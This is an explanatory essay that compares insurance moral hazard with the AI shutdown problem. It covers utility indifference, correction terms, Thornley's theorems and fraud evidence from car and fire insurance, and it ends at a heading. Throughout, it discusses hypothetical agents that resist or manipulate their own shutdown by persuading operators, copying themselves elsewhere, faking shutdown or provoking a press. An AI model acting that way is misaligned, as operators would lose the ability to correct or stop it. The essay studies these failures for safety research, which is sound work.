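# What insurance design can teach about stopping AI agents from manipulating their own shutdown

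## What do a shutdown button and an insurance policy have in common?

The shutdown problem is how to design an AI agent that stops when people tell it to, leaves that decision to them, and does useful work the rest of the time. An AI agent is a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, such as placing orders, running code, or steering a robot. Insurers face a similar problem. Promising to pay after a fire makes the policyholder mind a fire less, so the insurer must write the contract so that nobody burns down a building to collect. Insurers have worked on this since at least the 1860s, and the economics behind their contracts overlaps with the mathematics that AI researchers use for the shutdown problem.

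Suppose an agent buys stock for a warehouse, and its goal is to fill as many customer orders as possible. The people who run the warehouse have a button that stops the agent. If someone presses it at noon, the agent fills no orders in the afternoon, so a plan that keeps the button unpressed does better than an otherwise equal plan that doesn't. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A weak system never finds plans that keep the button unpressed, but a capable one, even with no fear of death, might hide a mistake from its operators, argue them out of pressing the button, or copy itself to another server.

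The formal work on this goes back to Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who modelled an agent that acts once, sees whether its programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. Thornley boils the problem down to three requirements. The agent should:

1. shut down when someone presses the shutdown button;
2. not try to prevent or cause the press;
3. otherwise pursue its goals competently.

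Without the last requirement, the problem would be trivial, because an agent that does nothing meets the other two. Such an agent wouldn't help in practice, since developers who had to choose between a useful agent and a safe one might well choose the useful one.

The ban on *causing* the press is needed because an agent that wants to be switched off can also be dangerous. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, with useful work as its second-best option. But it also lists ways this could go wrong, such as the AI shutting itself down by blowing up the world, or first releasing other powerful AI systems to make sure it gets shut down. Soares and colleagues describe a more ordinary danger, in which an agent that cannot reach its own button may do harm on purpose so that its programmers press it.

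Thorstad (2026) drops this ban in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* because we may want an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. That is a fair argument for allowing honest warnings, since an agent that reports a dangerous fault in itself helps its operators. But dropping the ban altogether also permits an agent to misbehave in order to be shut down, much as a policyholder might burn down an insured building to collect the payout.

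### The parts of a fire policy

New York law prescribes a standard fire policy, printed in full in the New York State Senate's *Fire insurance contracts; standard policy provisions; permissible variations* (2015). The insurer pays the property's cash value or the cost of repairing it, whichever is less, up to a stated limit and never more than the policyholder's own interest in the property. To collect, the policyholder must report the fire at once and, within sixty days, swear to a proof of loss that gives the fire's time and origin. The parts of the policy correspond to those of a shutdown design as follows.

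| Fire policy | Shutdown design |
|---|---|
| Policyholder | Agent |
| Insurer | Designer |
| Insured event: loss by fire | Shutdown |
| Trigger: proof of loss that the insurer accepts | Trigger: button press |
| Payout: money after the fire | Payout: utility added when the agent is shut down |
| Arson | Causing the press |
| Fire prevention | Preventing the press |

The analogy is imperfect because the two triggers work differently. In fire insurance, the trigger is evidence that a fire has happened, so a policyholder who forges the evidence can collect without a fire. Pressing a shutdown button causes the shutdown, so whoever controls the button controls the event itself.

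Insurers call the general problem moral hazard, meaning the change in behaviour that comes from being insured. Baker (1996), in *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard*, traces the term to an American guide for fire insurers, first published in 1862, which defined it as the danger from "motives to destroy property by fire, or permit its destruction". That definition covers both the arsonist and the owner who sees a frayed wire and leaves it. Modern economists have kept the idea but dropped most of the Victorian concern with character.

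Economists also divide moral hazard by whether it occurs before or after the insured event. Before the event, the insured person takes less care. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, explain that a homeowner bears the whole cost of guarding against fire but, once insured, gets only part of the benefit, because the insurer bears some of the loss. After the event, the insured person may be tempted to claim for a loss that never happened or to exaggerate a real one, which *Insurance Claims Fraud* (Muller, Schmeiser and Wagner, 2021) calls by the industry term "build-up". (Economists also apply "moral hazard after the event" to honest overspending, as when an insured patient chooses costlier treatment.) Behaviour before the event and behaviour after it call for different remedies, and researchers try to measure them separately. *Better Safe than Sorry*,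 a study of Dutch car insurance, models drivers' choices about risk separately from their choices about claims and reports some evidence of moral hazard.

With shutdown, most of the trouble comes before the event, when the agent can influence the chance that the button is pressed. But an agent could also make the equivalent of a false claim by appearing to shut down, collecting whatever reward its design gives for shutting down, and leaving a copy of itself running elsewhere.

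### When manipulation pays

We need two terms from decision theory to say when an agent has a reason to touch the button. Utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent prefers an outcome to the alternatives. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs, 2014) defines the expected utility of an act as the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability that the act leads to each one. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the act with the highest expected utility. We use words like "prefers" and "wants" without claiming that the agent has feelings. Thornley suggests that readers who dislike such words for machines replace them with "acts like it wants".

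Now let *R* be the utility of running on, *S* the utility of being shut down, and *P* the payout that the designer adds in the shutdown case. If the chance of shutdown is *p*, the agent's expected utility is

*p* × (*S* + *P*) + (1 − *p*) × *R*.

Suppose some action changes *p* by an amount *q*, and costs the agent *c* in time, energy or lost work. Lowering *p* by *q* moves that much probability from the shutdown outcome to the running outcome, and so gains *q* times the difference between them. Raising *p* does the reverse. Manipulation therefore pays when

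*q* × (gap between *R* and *S* + *P*) > *c*.

If *R* is larger than *S* + *P*, the agent gains by preventing the button press, and if *S* + *P* is larger, it gains by causing it.

Suppose continuing to run is worth 100 to the agent and shutting down is worth 20. With no payout, the gap is 80, so an action that cuts the probability of shutdown by 0.5 is worth 40 to the agent. It will take that action whenever it gives up less than 40 in value to do so. A payout of 80 on shutdown makes both outcomes worth 100, so the agent gains nothing by changing the probability.

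Suppose the warehouse then lands a big new customer, so continuing to run is now worth 130, while shutdown, payout included, is still worth 100. If the chance of a press is 0.5 and the agent can reduce it to zero, preventing shutdown raises its expected utility from 115 (half of 100 plus half of 130) to 130, a gain of 15. If the warehouse loses customers instead and the value of continuing to run falls to 60, the agent does best to make the press certain, which raises its expected utility from 80 to 100, a gain of 20. In both cases, manipulating the button is worthwhile even if doing so takes 10 off the agent's utility.

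A payout that was exactly right in the morning can be too large or too small by the afternoon. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that starts out indifferent to being shut down and then wins the lottery. They respond with a correction term, a payout that changes with the agent's prospects.

The same arithmetic applies outside AI, and *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a blog post that explains the 2015 paper, illustrates it with casino bets. A coin flip for $100 or $10 is worth $55 on average. A gambler should accept a smaller top prize of $90 if the chance of winning it rises to 75%, because the bet is then worth $70. But if a red box and a blue box each hold $100, and a coin flip decides which one the gambler gets, paying to shift the odds is a waste. Taking $10 out of the blue box to raise the chance of getting the red one to 75% lowers the average from $100 to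 $97.50.

The formula somewhat overstates what an agent loses by manipulating. In the proof by Soares and colleagues, the agent loses progress on the task, but this loss counts only if the button stays unpressed, since an agent that has shut down gets the same fixed utility either way. The formula also counts some innocent behaviour as manipulation. An agent that takes extra trouble to make its work safe may reassure its programmers and so lower the chance of a press, and Soares and colleagues say explicitly that such an action can fit their description without being manipulative. The inequality shows when an agent has an incentive to change the probability of a press, but not whether a particular way of changing it is objectionable.

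Thornley argues that designers gain little security by leaving the gap alone and making manipulation require a large sacrifice. He proves that, given some further conditions on their preferences, agents with at least a little patience, who will sometimes accept less now for more later, will in some cases give up early progress in order to manipulate the button later. The more patient they are, the more they will give up. Designers cannot simply remove patience, because it is much of what makes an agent useful. Another of his theorems does not require exact utilities. Under six conditions, most of them mild, any agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers the unpressed outcome, and try to cause the press if it prefers the pressed one.

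Thorstad is right to press for evidence of how wide the gap is in a real system. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and such an agent could value stopping on request quite highly. That would narrow the gap before anyone adds a payout. The usual argument that almost any goal favours self-preservation does little to establish how an agent weighs one goal against another, and the shutdown tests on language models that Thorstad reviews had mixed results.

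### Where the comparison is imperfect

Insurance and shutdown design differ most over prevention. In Parra and Winter's model of accidents, the policyholder's choice of care follows the same logic as the formula. People take more care until the effort of taking a little more equals the benefit, which is the drop in the chance of an accident times the difference in utility between having no accident and having one. Full coverage removes that difference, so people take no care. Insurers see this as a failure because every skipped precaution raises the expected payout, and they write contracts to discourage it. New York's standard policy, for example, excludes losses caused by the owner's neglect to use all reasonable means to save the property, and losses that occur while the owner knowingly lets the hazard increase. The shutdown designer, by contrast, wants the agent to be indifferent, because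 an agent that works hard to avoid shutdown is dangerous.

Money is also a poor stand-in for utility. In 1738, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli distinguished the expected amount of a gain from its expected value to the person who receives it. A fire insurer can estimate the cash value of a house but not what it meant to the people who lived there, so a cheque for the full amount may leave them worse off than before, or better off if they had wanted to move anyway. The designer of an AI agent can in principle set the payout directly in units of the agent's utility, but only if someone wrote down the agent's utility function. Today's most capable systems are instead produced by a long automated process of trial and error, and Thornley notes that even the engineers who oversee it have little idea what goes on inside the resulting systems.

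Insurance also relies on legal rules that work because the policyholder signed a contract and has something to lose in court. A policyholder chooses to buy the policy and, in New York, may cancel it at any time. Fraud voids the whole policy. If the two sides disagree about the size of the loss, either can demand an appraisal. Each side then names an appraiser, an umpire settles any differences between the appraisers, and the resulting figure binds both sides. A policyholder who has met the policy's requirements can also sue over an unpaid claim within two years of the loss. An agent, by contrast, never agreed to its utility function and cannot cancel it, and the designer can't count on suing an agent that has already taken control of its own button.

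Finally, an insurer can tolerate some cheating. Checking claims costs money, and Picard (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud*, describes insurers that check only some of them, at random or when a claim looks suspicious. Baker points out that a large pool could include people the insurer considers likely to be careless or dishonest, as long as it charged them more, because their losses would still be predictable on average. Nineteenth-century insurers mostly turned such people away anyway. A company with a hundred thousand policies can pay for a few arsons and recover the money through premiums. A designer cannot spread the loss this way when one powerful agent disables its button. Running many copies of the agent would not help, since a flaw that leads one copy to disable its button is probably present in all the others.

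## Can a payout make an agent indifferent to being shut down?

A payout can remove an agent's reason to tamper with its shutdown button, but only by distorting its other plans. Insurers call a payment that restores a loss and no more an indemnity. AI researchers apply the same idea to shutdown and call it utility indifference. An agent with full indemnity plans its work as though nobody will ever press the button, much as a landowner who expects full compensation may go on building in the path of a new road.

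### A guard with a detonator

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a guard ready to blow it up at the first hint of betrayal. An AI clever enough to betray its makers would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as a successful betrayal, it would gain nothing by seizing the detonator, and trying to would add a step at which its plan could go wrong. Armstrong expects such an AI to leave the detonator alone, so the guard can still use it.

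A designer who knew the AI's goals well enough to calculate the value of a successful betrayal would rule out betrayal directly, so Armstrong's method doesn't require that knowledge. He takes an event with two possible outcomes, such as a quantum measurement, and connects one outcome to the explosives. For each history that could lead up to the event, he subtracts the AI's average utility across the worlds with the explosive outcome from its average across the worlds with the harmless one. He then adds the difference to the utility of every world with the explosive outcome. This makes the two averages equal whatever the AI's goals are. Armstrong proves that an AI with this adjusted utility makes the same decisions before the event however likely the explosive outcome is.

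Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement because its probability stays fixed. (His formula could also divide zero by zero if the AI worked out in advance that the harmless outcome was impossible.) A shutdown button is harder to handle because people decide whether to press it after watching what the agent does.

### Why a fixed reward fails

Five years later Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, adapted the idea to a shutdown button. In their model, the agent acts once before it learns whether the button has been pressed and once after. Two utility functions guide it: *U_N* describes normal work, and *U_S* rewards shutting down. The programmers want the button because they may have got *U_N* wrong.

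The obvious way to combine *U_N* and *U_S* is to use *U_N* if nobody presses the button and *U_S* if somebody does, with *U_S* giving a fixed reward for shutting down and a smaller one for carrying on. Any such rewards will get the agent to shut down once it sees the press, but the size of the reward for shutting down also affects what the agent does beforehand.

Suppose the warehouse agent expects 100 if it keeps running and thinks there is a 50% chance that its operators will press the shutdown button. It could spend part of the morning persuading them not to, which would cut that chance to 10% but leave it with only 90 if it keeps running. If the reward for shutting down is *c*, the agent expects 50 + 0.5*c* from working normally and 81 + 0.1*c* from persuading them. It therefore persuades them whenever *c* is below 77.5. Soares and colleagues prove the general result in their Theorem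 1. For any action that makes a press less likely but reduces the value of normal work, a low enough shutdown reward makes the agent prefer that action.

Their Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, in which the agent tries to make a press more likely. If the agent could instead spend the morning alarming its operators, raising the chance of a press to 90% with the same loss, it would expect 9 + 0.9*c*. This is more than it would expect from getting on with its work once *c* passes 102.5.

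Any reward between 77.5 and 102.5 therefore keeps this agent from manipulating its operators. But the range shrinks as manipulation reduces the agent's payoff by less. If talking the operators out of a shutdown or alarming them into one reduces the payoff by 1 instead of 10, the reward has to lie between 97.75 and 100.25. If manipulation doesn't reduce the payoff at all, the reward has to be exactly 100. More capable agents will presumably find ways to manipulate people that reduce their payoff less, so the designer has the least room for error with the most capable agents, which matter most.

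In a model this simple, the designer could set the reward equal to the most utility the agent can get if nobody presses the shutdown button. In practice, nobody knows that figure when building the agent, and it changes as the agent works.

### The correction term

Soares and colleagues replace the fixed reward with one that depends on the agent's own expectations. If someone presses the button after the agent has taken a first action *a*, the agent receives *U_S* plus a correction term:

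*f*(*a*) = E[*U_N* | no press; *a*] − E[*U_S* | press; *a*]

Here E means expected utility and the vertical bar means "given". The formula adds a bonus equal to the normal utility the agent would expect without a press. This compensates the agent for the work it will miss, so it has no reason to prevent the press. The formula also subtracts a penalty equal to the shutdown utility the agent would expect after a press. This cancels whatever the agent would have liked about shutting down, so it has no reason to cause the press either.

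For the warehouse agent, the correction starts at 80 and rises to 110 when the big new customer arrives. An agent that takes more steps needs a separate bonus and penalty for every possible history.

The designer can work out the correction without circular reasoning, even though the correction depends on what the agent will do after a press, and what the agent does depends on its utility, which includes the correction. Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change behaviour, as Arbital's wiki article *Utility indifference* points out. By the time the agent sees the press, its first action is in the past, so the correction is the same number for every final action. The agent therefore does what *U_S* alone would have it do, which is to shut down. Soares and colleagues state this as Theorem 3.

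Their main result, Theorem 4, is that the agent will not give up any normal utility, however little, to change the chance of a press. If nobody presses the button, the agent expects the normal utility of whatever first action it takes. If somebody does, it expects the shutdown utility, minus that same shutdown utility, plus the normal utility it would have expected from that action without a press. These two totals are equal, so their weighted average is the same whatever the chance of a press. An action that changes that chance but lowers normal utility therefore leaves the agent worse off.

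This makes small obstacles useful. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) recommends building the agent and its button so that pressing or disabling the button takes substantial physical resources. The agent in its example makes cars, and it would rather spend those resources on cars than on a button that offers it nothing. But the correction term doesn't cancel a separate reason to touch the button that was already in *U_N*, so the agent would disable the button if doing so yielded a few more cars.

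The designer also has to value the loss at the right moment. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version that pays the agent what it expects to receive, calculated when it reaches the point where someone can press the button. (CIRL is a model in which a machine learns a person's goals while helping to achieve them.) The agent may still avoid reaching that point, because the payout covers only what it still has to lose by then and not what it has already lost on the way. The paper suggests paying what the agent would have expected if it had avoided shutdown.

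Even with the right payout, indifference isn't enough without help from people. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which indifference produces a weak form of obedience to shutdown instructions. People have to stay vigilant and remain able to switch off the agent and any other agents it has built. The agent has to believe there is some chance of receiving each possible instruction, and it has to lose nothing by being cautious. That last condition is demanding because caution takes at least some time in most jobs.

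Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) observe that insurers in competitive markets typically sell incomplete cover, because full cover leaves policyholders no reason to take care. They add that the usual results about efficient markets can hold again when insurers can observe people's precautions. Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, also distinguishes insurers who observe care from those who don't. A shutdown designer wants the agent to stop taking care to avoid shutdown, but full cover also removes care that the designer would like to keep.

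### Building in the path of the road

Theorem 5 describes the side effect. Before the agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like one that follows *U_N* and believes that nobody will press it. Even if it knows that a press is likely, it chooses the plan that does best without a press and ignores how that plan turns out with one, because it expects the same utility either way.

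Suppose the warehouse will probably shut the agent down at noon, and the agent can order a truckload of fresh fish to sell in the afternoon. If someone presses the shutdown button, the fish will rot. The correction term compensates the agent for the sales it would have made, so it orders the fish.

Economists found the same pattern in land use. Under the Fifth Amendment, the US government may take private land for public use if it pays just compensation, which courts define as fair market value. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, studied how compensation affects owners' use of land the government might take. They found that when the government's decision doesn't depend on how the land is used, owners invest efficiently if they receive no compensation, but not if they are compensated in full.

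If a plot of land has a 50% chance of being taken for a road, the owner's decision to build on it can depend on compensation. Say a building would cost $60,000 and add $100,000 to the plot's value, but would be worthless if the road came. On average it adds only $50,000, so it isn't worth putting up. An owner who expects full compensation, however, gets the $100,000 with or without the road, and so builds. Miceli and Segerson model this in *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation* (2007), and in their model the chance of losing the land doesn't affect the owner's decision. For the same reason, the chance of being shut down doesn't affect the agent's decision under Theorem 4.

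Not every economist accepts the result about land. Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, concludes that investment is efficient whatever the compensation rule. Miceli and Segerson describe a related model in which owners also pay the taxes that fund compensation. An owner who builds more raises both her expected payout and her tax bill, and the two effects cancel. Nobody taxes an agent to fund its correction term, so this answer doesn't help with shutdown.

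The remedy in Miceli and Segerson's survey is a lump sum that stays the same whatever the owner builds. If owners can also affect the government's decision through what they build, the lump sum should equal the value of the land with an efficient amount of building on it. In the example, that is the value of the bare plot. The owner then bears the loss if she builds and the road comes, so she doesn't build.

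A lump sum discourages wasteful building, but it would not work for an agent that can interfere with its own shutdown button. Suppose the landowner could bribe an official to move the road. With the lump sum, building and bribing together would gain her $40,000 minus the bribe, so she would be willing to pay $30,000. With full compensation, she would build even though it was wasteful, but she would pay nothing to move the road.

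The harm from this side effect depends on the plan. The building is worth putting up whenever the chance of the road is below 40%, so full compensation misleads the owner only above that level. An agent that ignores a 1% chance of shutdown will usually make much the same plans as one that allows for it. The exceptions are plans that would do great damage if interrupted, such as changing a hospital's records. The same indifference can also lead the agent to arrange for its shutdown button to be pressed after bad luck, and to neglect the upkeep of its shutdown mechanism.

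### Would anyone choose this cover?

If insurance is fairly priced, meaning that the premium equals the average payout, a sensible person would buy exactly enough cover to make her indifferent to losing something that money can replace. Cook and Graham (1977) showed in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* that this is usually not true of things that money can't replace, such as family snapshots, good health or a pet.

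Suppose a woman has $100,000 and a dog, and losing the dog would be as bad for her as losing half her money. Given how she values money, she would need another $100,000 to be as well off without the dog as with it. An insurer offers, at a fair price, to pay her that amount if the dog dies. She may still turn it down, because insurance would leave her with less money if the dog lives and more if it dies, and an extra dollar might do her no more good in one case than in the other. In an example of this form from Cook and Graham, the person buys no cover for the irreplaceable thing and still hopes to keep it.

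A buyer of fairly priced insurance generally chooses enough cover to make her last dollar equally valuable whether or not the loss happens. The correction term equalizes total utility instead. Cook and Graham find that if people would pay more to keep the insured thing as they got richer, they will buy too little cover to be indifferent to losing it. Cook and Graham think this is the usual case. If people would pay less as they got richer, they would buy so much cover that they preferred the loss, though Cook and Graham couldn't think of a clear example.

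Their analysis assumes that the owner can't affect the chance of the loss, so it describes what people want to buy and leaves out moral hazard. Even so, it shows that a designer who wants indifference has to impose it, rather than let the agent trade resources for shutdown cover until it is satisfied. An agent could be fully satisfied with its cover and still want to keep running.

### Why exact indifference is rare

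The correction term has to keep adjusting because an agent with ordinary preferences is indifferent between running on and shutting down only by coincidence. Thornley makes this precise. His agent can try to prevent a press, leave the button alone, or try to cause a press, and its choice affects only how likely a press is. His First Theorem, on which an agent acts on any preference it has about the press, relies on six conditions:

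- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- **Backward Induction:** the agent predicts what will happen at the next step, including its own choices, and judges its present actions by those predictions.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** the agent doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it tried to interfere with the button.
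- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** if the agent is indifferent between two prospects, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Better Chances:** the agent prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting the one instead of the other.

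In the proof, Backward Induction implies that the agent treats each action as a gamble between a future where the shutdown button is pressed and one where it isn't. The agent then picks the action most likely to lead to the future it prefers, by Better Chances. So even a slight preference makes it interfere with the button when it gives up nothing by doing so.

Thornley's Second Theorem explains why most agents will have such a preference. It keeps the assumptions of Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. So if such an agent has no preference between two prospects and prefers a third to one of them, it also prefers the third to the other.

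Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. Its run can be short or long, and in either case it can find from zero to five facts. To be useful, it should prefer finding more facts to finding fewer, at least between runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three facts, then it must prefer a four-fact run of either length to a three-fact run of the other length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to interfere with the button. A fixed payout for short runs changes which pairs the agent is indifferent between, but it can't make the agent indifferent in more than six.

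Thornley notes that the correction term escapes this limit by breaking Option Set Independence. How much the agent values being shut down after finding three facts depends on what it could otherwise have found. If it could have found two more, the shutdown counts as five facts, and if there was nothing left to find, it counts as three. Thornley thinks this approach shows some promise but points to the flaws that Soares and colleagues found in it. He has been exploring agents that break Completeness instead. Such an agent can have no preference between a short run and a long one, and still have none after one of them gets slightly better. An exactly indifferent agent would then prefer the improved one. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) still described designing an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

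### Betting on a shutdown

A better formula can't fully fix the indifference approach. The blog post *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* proves that two reasonable requirements conflict. The first, which the post calls making "sane pure bets", is that if two actions lead to the same chance of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected utility. The second is a weak form of indifference. If one action is better than another considering only cases with a shutdown, and also better considering only cases without one, the agent should prefer it, however the two actions affect the chance of shutdown.

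The proof uses a war between Northland and Southland, and the agent should be indifferent to who wins. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is such an eloquent pacifist that whichever country he visits will probably surrender. He also charges a small fee for carrying a bet against the country he is visiting.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
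|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, a sane bettor backs Southland. But sending him to Southland with the same bet saves the fee, which pays 0.1 more whoever wins, so an indifferent agent prefers that. Southland will now probably lose, so a sane bettor backs Northland instead. Sending the courier to Northland with that bet also saves the fee, which brings the agent back to where it began. Each step is an improvement by one of the two requirements, so an agent that met both would cycle forever. The post shows that a similar trap exists for any utility function that ranks at least one outcome above another.

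So any design has to give up one of the requirements, at least in some situations. The landowner with a lump sum bets sensibly but will pay to move the road. An agent with a correction term stays indifferent to whether the button is pressed, but it bets badly because it counts only the case where nobody presses it. According to the post, such an agent would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if someone does, even when a press is very likely.

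Many ordinary projects are bets on whether an agent will be shut down, though few agents will be offered such a bet directly. For example, an agent that starts building a factory that would be dangerous to abandon is betting that it won't be shut down before the factory is finished.

One commenter on the post doubts that sane betting is worth having. He imagines an AI that wants to make people more intelligent. It could run careful studies with people's consent, or it could release a virus that boosts intelligence and also makes everyone love the AI too much to shut it down. The chance of a press is close to zero either way, and the virus gets results sooner, so the sane bettor picks the virus. The example is a good reason not to treat the betting requirement as a definition of safe behaviour. The paperclip bet is still unwise, though, and a well-designed agent would have to refuse both that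 bet and the virus.

### Dropping it when told

All these designs try to stop the agent from caring about shutdown. Thorstad argues that it may be enough for the agent to care about whether it has been asked to shut down. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it than not, but once told to drop it, it would rather do that. Thorstad says that Thornley's First Theorem covers only unconditional preferences, like the one the dog has before anyone tells it to drop the thing.

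He adds a step to the model in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. The request can change the agent's mind in two ways. First, people who urgently want to stop a machine may have seen a danger the machine missed. An agent that takes the warning seriously will think a catastrophe more likely if it carries on, and may now prefer to stop. Second, carrying on would now mean defying someone. An agent that respects what people want could dislike that for its own sake, and then Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation fails and the theorem no longer applies.

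Where this works, it is better than a payout, because the agent stops for a good reason and can still account for the chance of shutdown when it plans. But it works only if the agent trusts people's judgement about the matter in dispute. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and whose programmers assume they can correct it by telling it they are unhappy. The agent might study people to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more. It would still resist being switched off to stop it from drugging them, because shutdown would leave them less satisfied by its measure.

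Thorstad replies to such worries that an agent that sometimes fails to do what people want is far from being one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He wants those who expect the catastrophe to state and defend their assumptions. That is reasonable, but his model begins when someone has the chance to make a request, and an agent may have been at work for hours by then. Even an agent that would obey any request to shut down may still gain by making sure that nobody sees a reason to make one.

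## What happens when the payout is larger or smaller than the loss?

Insurers seldom pay exactly what a policyholder has lost, and their records show how people respond. When the payout exceeds the loss, some owners fake thefts, burn buildings or let them decay. When it falls short, people take more care, but they also delay, bundle and inflate their claims. An agent whose payout is larger or smaller than its loss could respond in similar ways.

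### Stolen cars in Quebec and Taiwan

Car insurance usually pays what the car was worth at the time of the loss. *Replacement cost and replacement insurance*, from Quebec's financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers, gives the example of a truck that cost $30,000 new and is worth $10,000 a few years later. After an accident, the insurer pays at most $10,000. For an extra premium, the owner can add a replacement cost endorsement, which covers the lost value, so the insurer pays for a new vehicle if the old one is stolen.

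A car loses value every month, but under the replacement cost endorsement the payout stays at the price of a new car. The gap between the payout and the loss is therefore widest just before the endorsement ends, usually 24 months after the purchase of a new car, and an owner who plans to fake a theft gains most by waiting until then. *Replacement Cost Endorsement and Opportunistic Fraud in Automobile Insurance* (Dionne and Gagné, 2002) found this pattern in theft claims, with owners who had the endorsement showing a higher probability of theft near its end.

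Faked thefts are only one possible reason for more claims. People who park on dangerous streets may be more eager to buy the endorsement, which economists call adverse selection. People who have it may also stop locking the garage. To tell these explanations apart, Dionne and Gagné looked at when each theft happened and whether the thief took the whole car or only part of it. The endorsement adds little or nothing to the payout for a partial theft, so owners have little reason to fake one. Dionne (2012), in *The Empirical Measure of Information Problems with Emphasis on Insurance Fraud*, sets out what each explanation predicts for owners with the endorsement.

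| Explanation | Partial thefts | Total thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Owners at higher risk buy the endorsement | More throughout | More throughout |
| Owners with the endorsement take less care | More, especially near the end | More, especially near the end |
| Owners fake thefts | No difference | More near the end only |

Dionne and Gagné first predicted which drivers would have the endorsement, using details of the drivers and their cars, including the risk of theft those details implied. They then checked whether knowing about an actual theft improved the prediction. Knowing about a total theft did, but only when the endorsement was about to expire. At the beginning and in the middle of the cover, it made no significant difference. This pattern fits faked thefts and counts against adverse selection, which should have shown up from the start.

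The case against carelessness is weaker because it depends on the same precautions preventing both kinds of theft. That is roughly true of locking the garage, but not of keeping the car keys safe. An owner who grows careless about where she leaves her keys mostly risks losing the whole car, so this test can't distinguish her from an owner who pays somebody to take it.

Dionne and Wang (2011), in *Does Opportunistic Fraud in Automobile Theft Insurance Fluctuate with the Business Cycle?*, ran a similar test month by month on 1.76 million observations from Taiwan's largest property insurer. The Taiwanese endorsement lasts a year and pays what the car was worth at the start of that year. Owners with the endorsement made more claims for total theft than otherwise similar owners, but only after the sixth month. Claims for partial theft showed no such pattern, but that sample was only about a third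 as large, so the test was more likely to miss a small effect.

Dionne and Wang also studied a contract whose payout falls below the car's market value as the year goes on. It has no deductible, which is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays first, but the insurer takes 3% off the payout in the first month and 25% by the twelfth, when the car has lost only about 15% of its market value. For a car worth $20,000 at the start of the year, the two contracts would pay roughly as follows.

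| | First month | Twelfth month |
|---|---|---|
| Market value of the car | $19,400 | $17,000 |
| Payout with replacement cost and a 10% deductible | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Payout with depreciation and no deductible | $19,400 | $15,000 |

Over the year, the payout under replacement cost cover goes from less than the car is worth to more. Under the cover without a deductible, the payout starts equal to the car's value and ends well below it, and the extra theft claims came only in the first months of the year. A general habit of claiming late in the year can't explain the claim patterns under both contracts, but owners who compare the payout with the car's value would produce both.

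A dishonest owner may sell the car on the black market and also collect the insurance, so faking a theft can be profitable even when the payout is no more than the car is worth. Similarly, an agent could collect its shutdown payout while a copy of it keeps running elsewhere.

Both patterns were stronger in recessions, when owners presumably needed the money more or had less to lose if caught. But Dionne also reviews later research in which owners who maintained their cars properly did not fake thefts, even when they had the replacement cost endorsement.

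### When a house is worth less than its insurance

The payout on a house can also stop matching the loss, because the cost of rebuilding depends on wages and materials, while the selling price also depends on the neighbourhood. Suppose a house would cost $150,000 to rebuild and sells for $200,000 with its land, while the bare plot would sell for $40,000. A fire would cost the owner $160,000, so a $150,000 payout gives her no reason to start one. If the neighbourhood declines until the house sells for $80,000 and the bare plot for $10,000, a fire would cost her only $70,000. She is then over-insured if her policy still pays $150,000.

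Eriksen and Carson (2015), in *A Burning Question*, compared local house prices with the recorded causes of 4.8 million fires in the United States between 1986 and 2010. When local prices fell, both arson and the total number of fires rose. The total matters because an owner may disguise arson as an accident. A price fall of 10% to 15% over six months was associated with about 3.8 extra fires per million residents a month. For comparison, fire departments recorded about 6.5 arsons per million residents a month over the period.

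Eriksen and Carson also found that the link between falling house prices and arson was stronger in states where lenders can pursue homeowners for any debt left after foreclosure. In those states, an owner who owes more than her house is worth can't escape the debt by giving up the house, so an insurance payout is worth more to her. Falling prices often come with unemployment and empty houses, which could lead to more fires without any insurance fraud, but they don't obviously explain the difference between states.

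PropertyCasualty360's *Subprime is it causing arson* (2008) reports contrary evidence from a fire analyst named Hall, who found no notable increase in intentional fires during recession years over nearly three decades. He also notes that juveniles account for half of arson arrests, and that other fire-setters act from revenge or spite more often than for money. An increase in arson by indebted owners in a few cities might not show up in totals made up largely of such fires. Hall's finding suggests that arson for profit is a small share of intentional fires, but it doesn't show that owners ignore what they would gain.

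### Landlords and the FAIR plans

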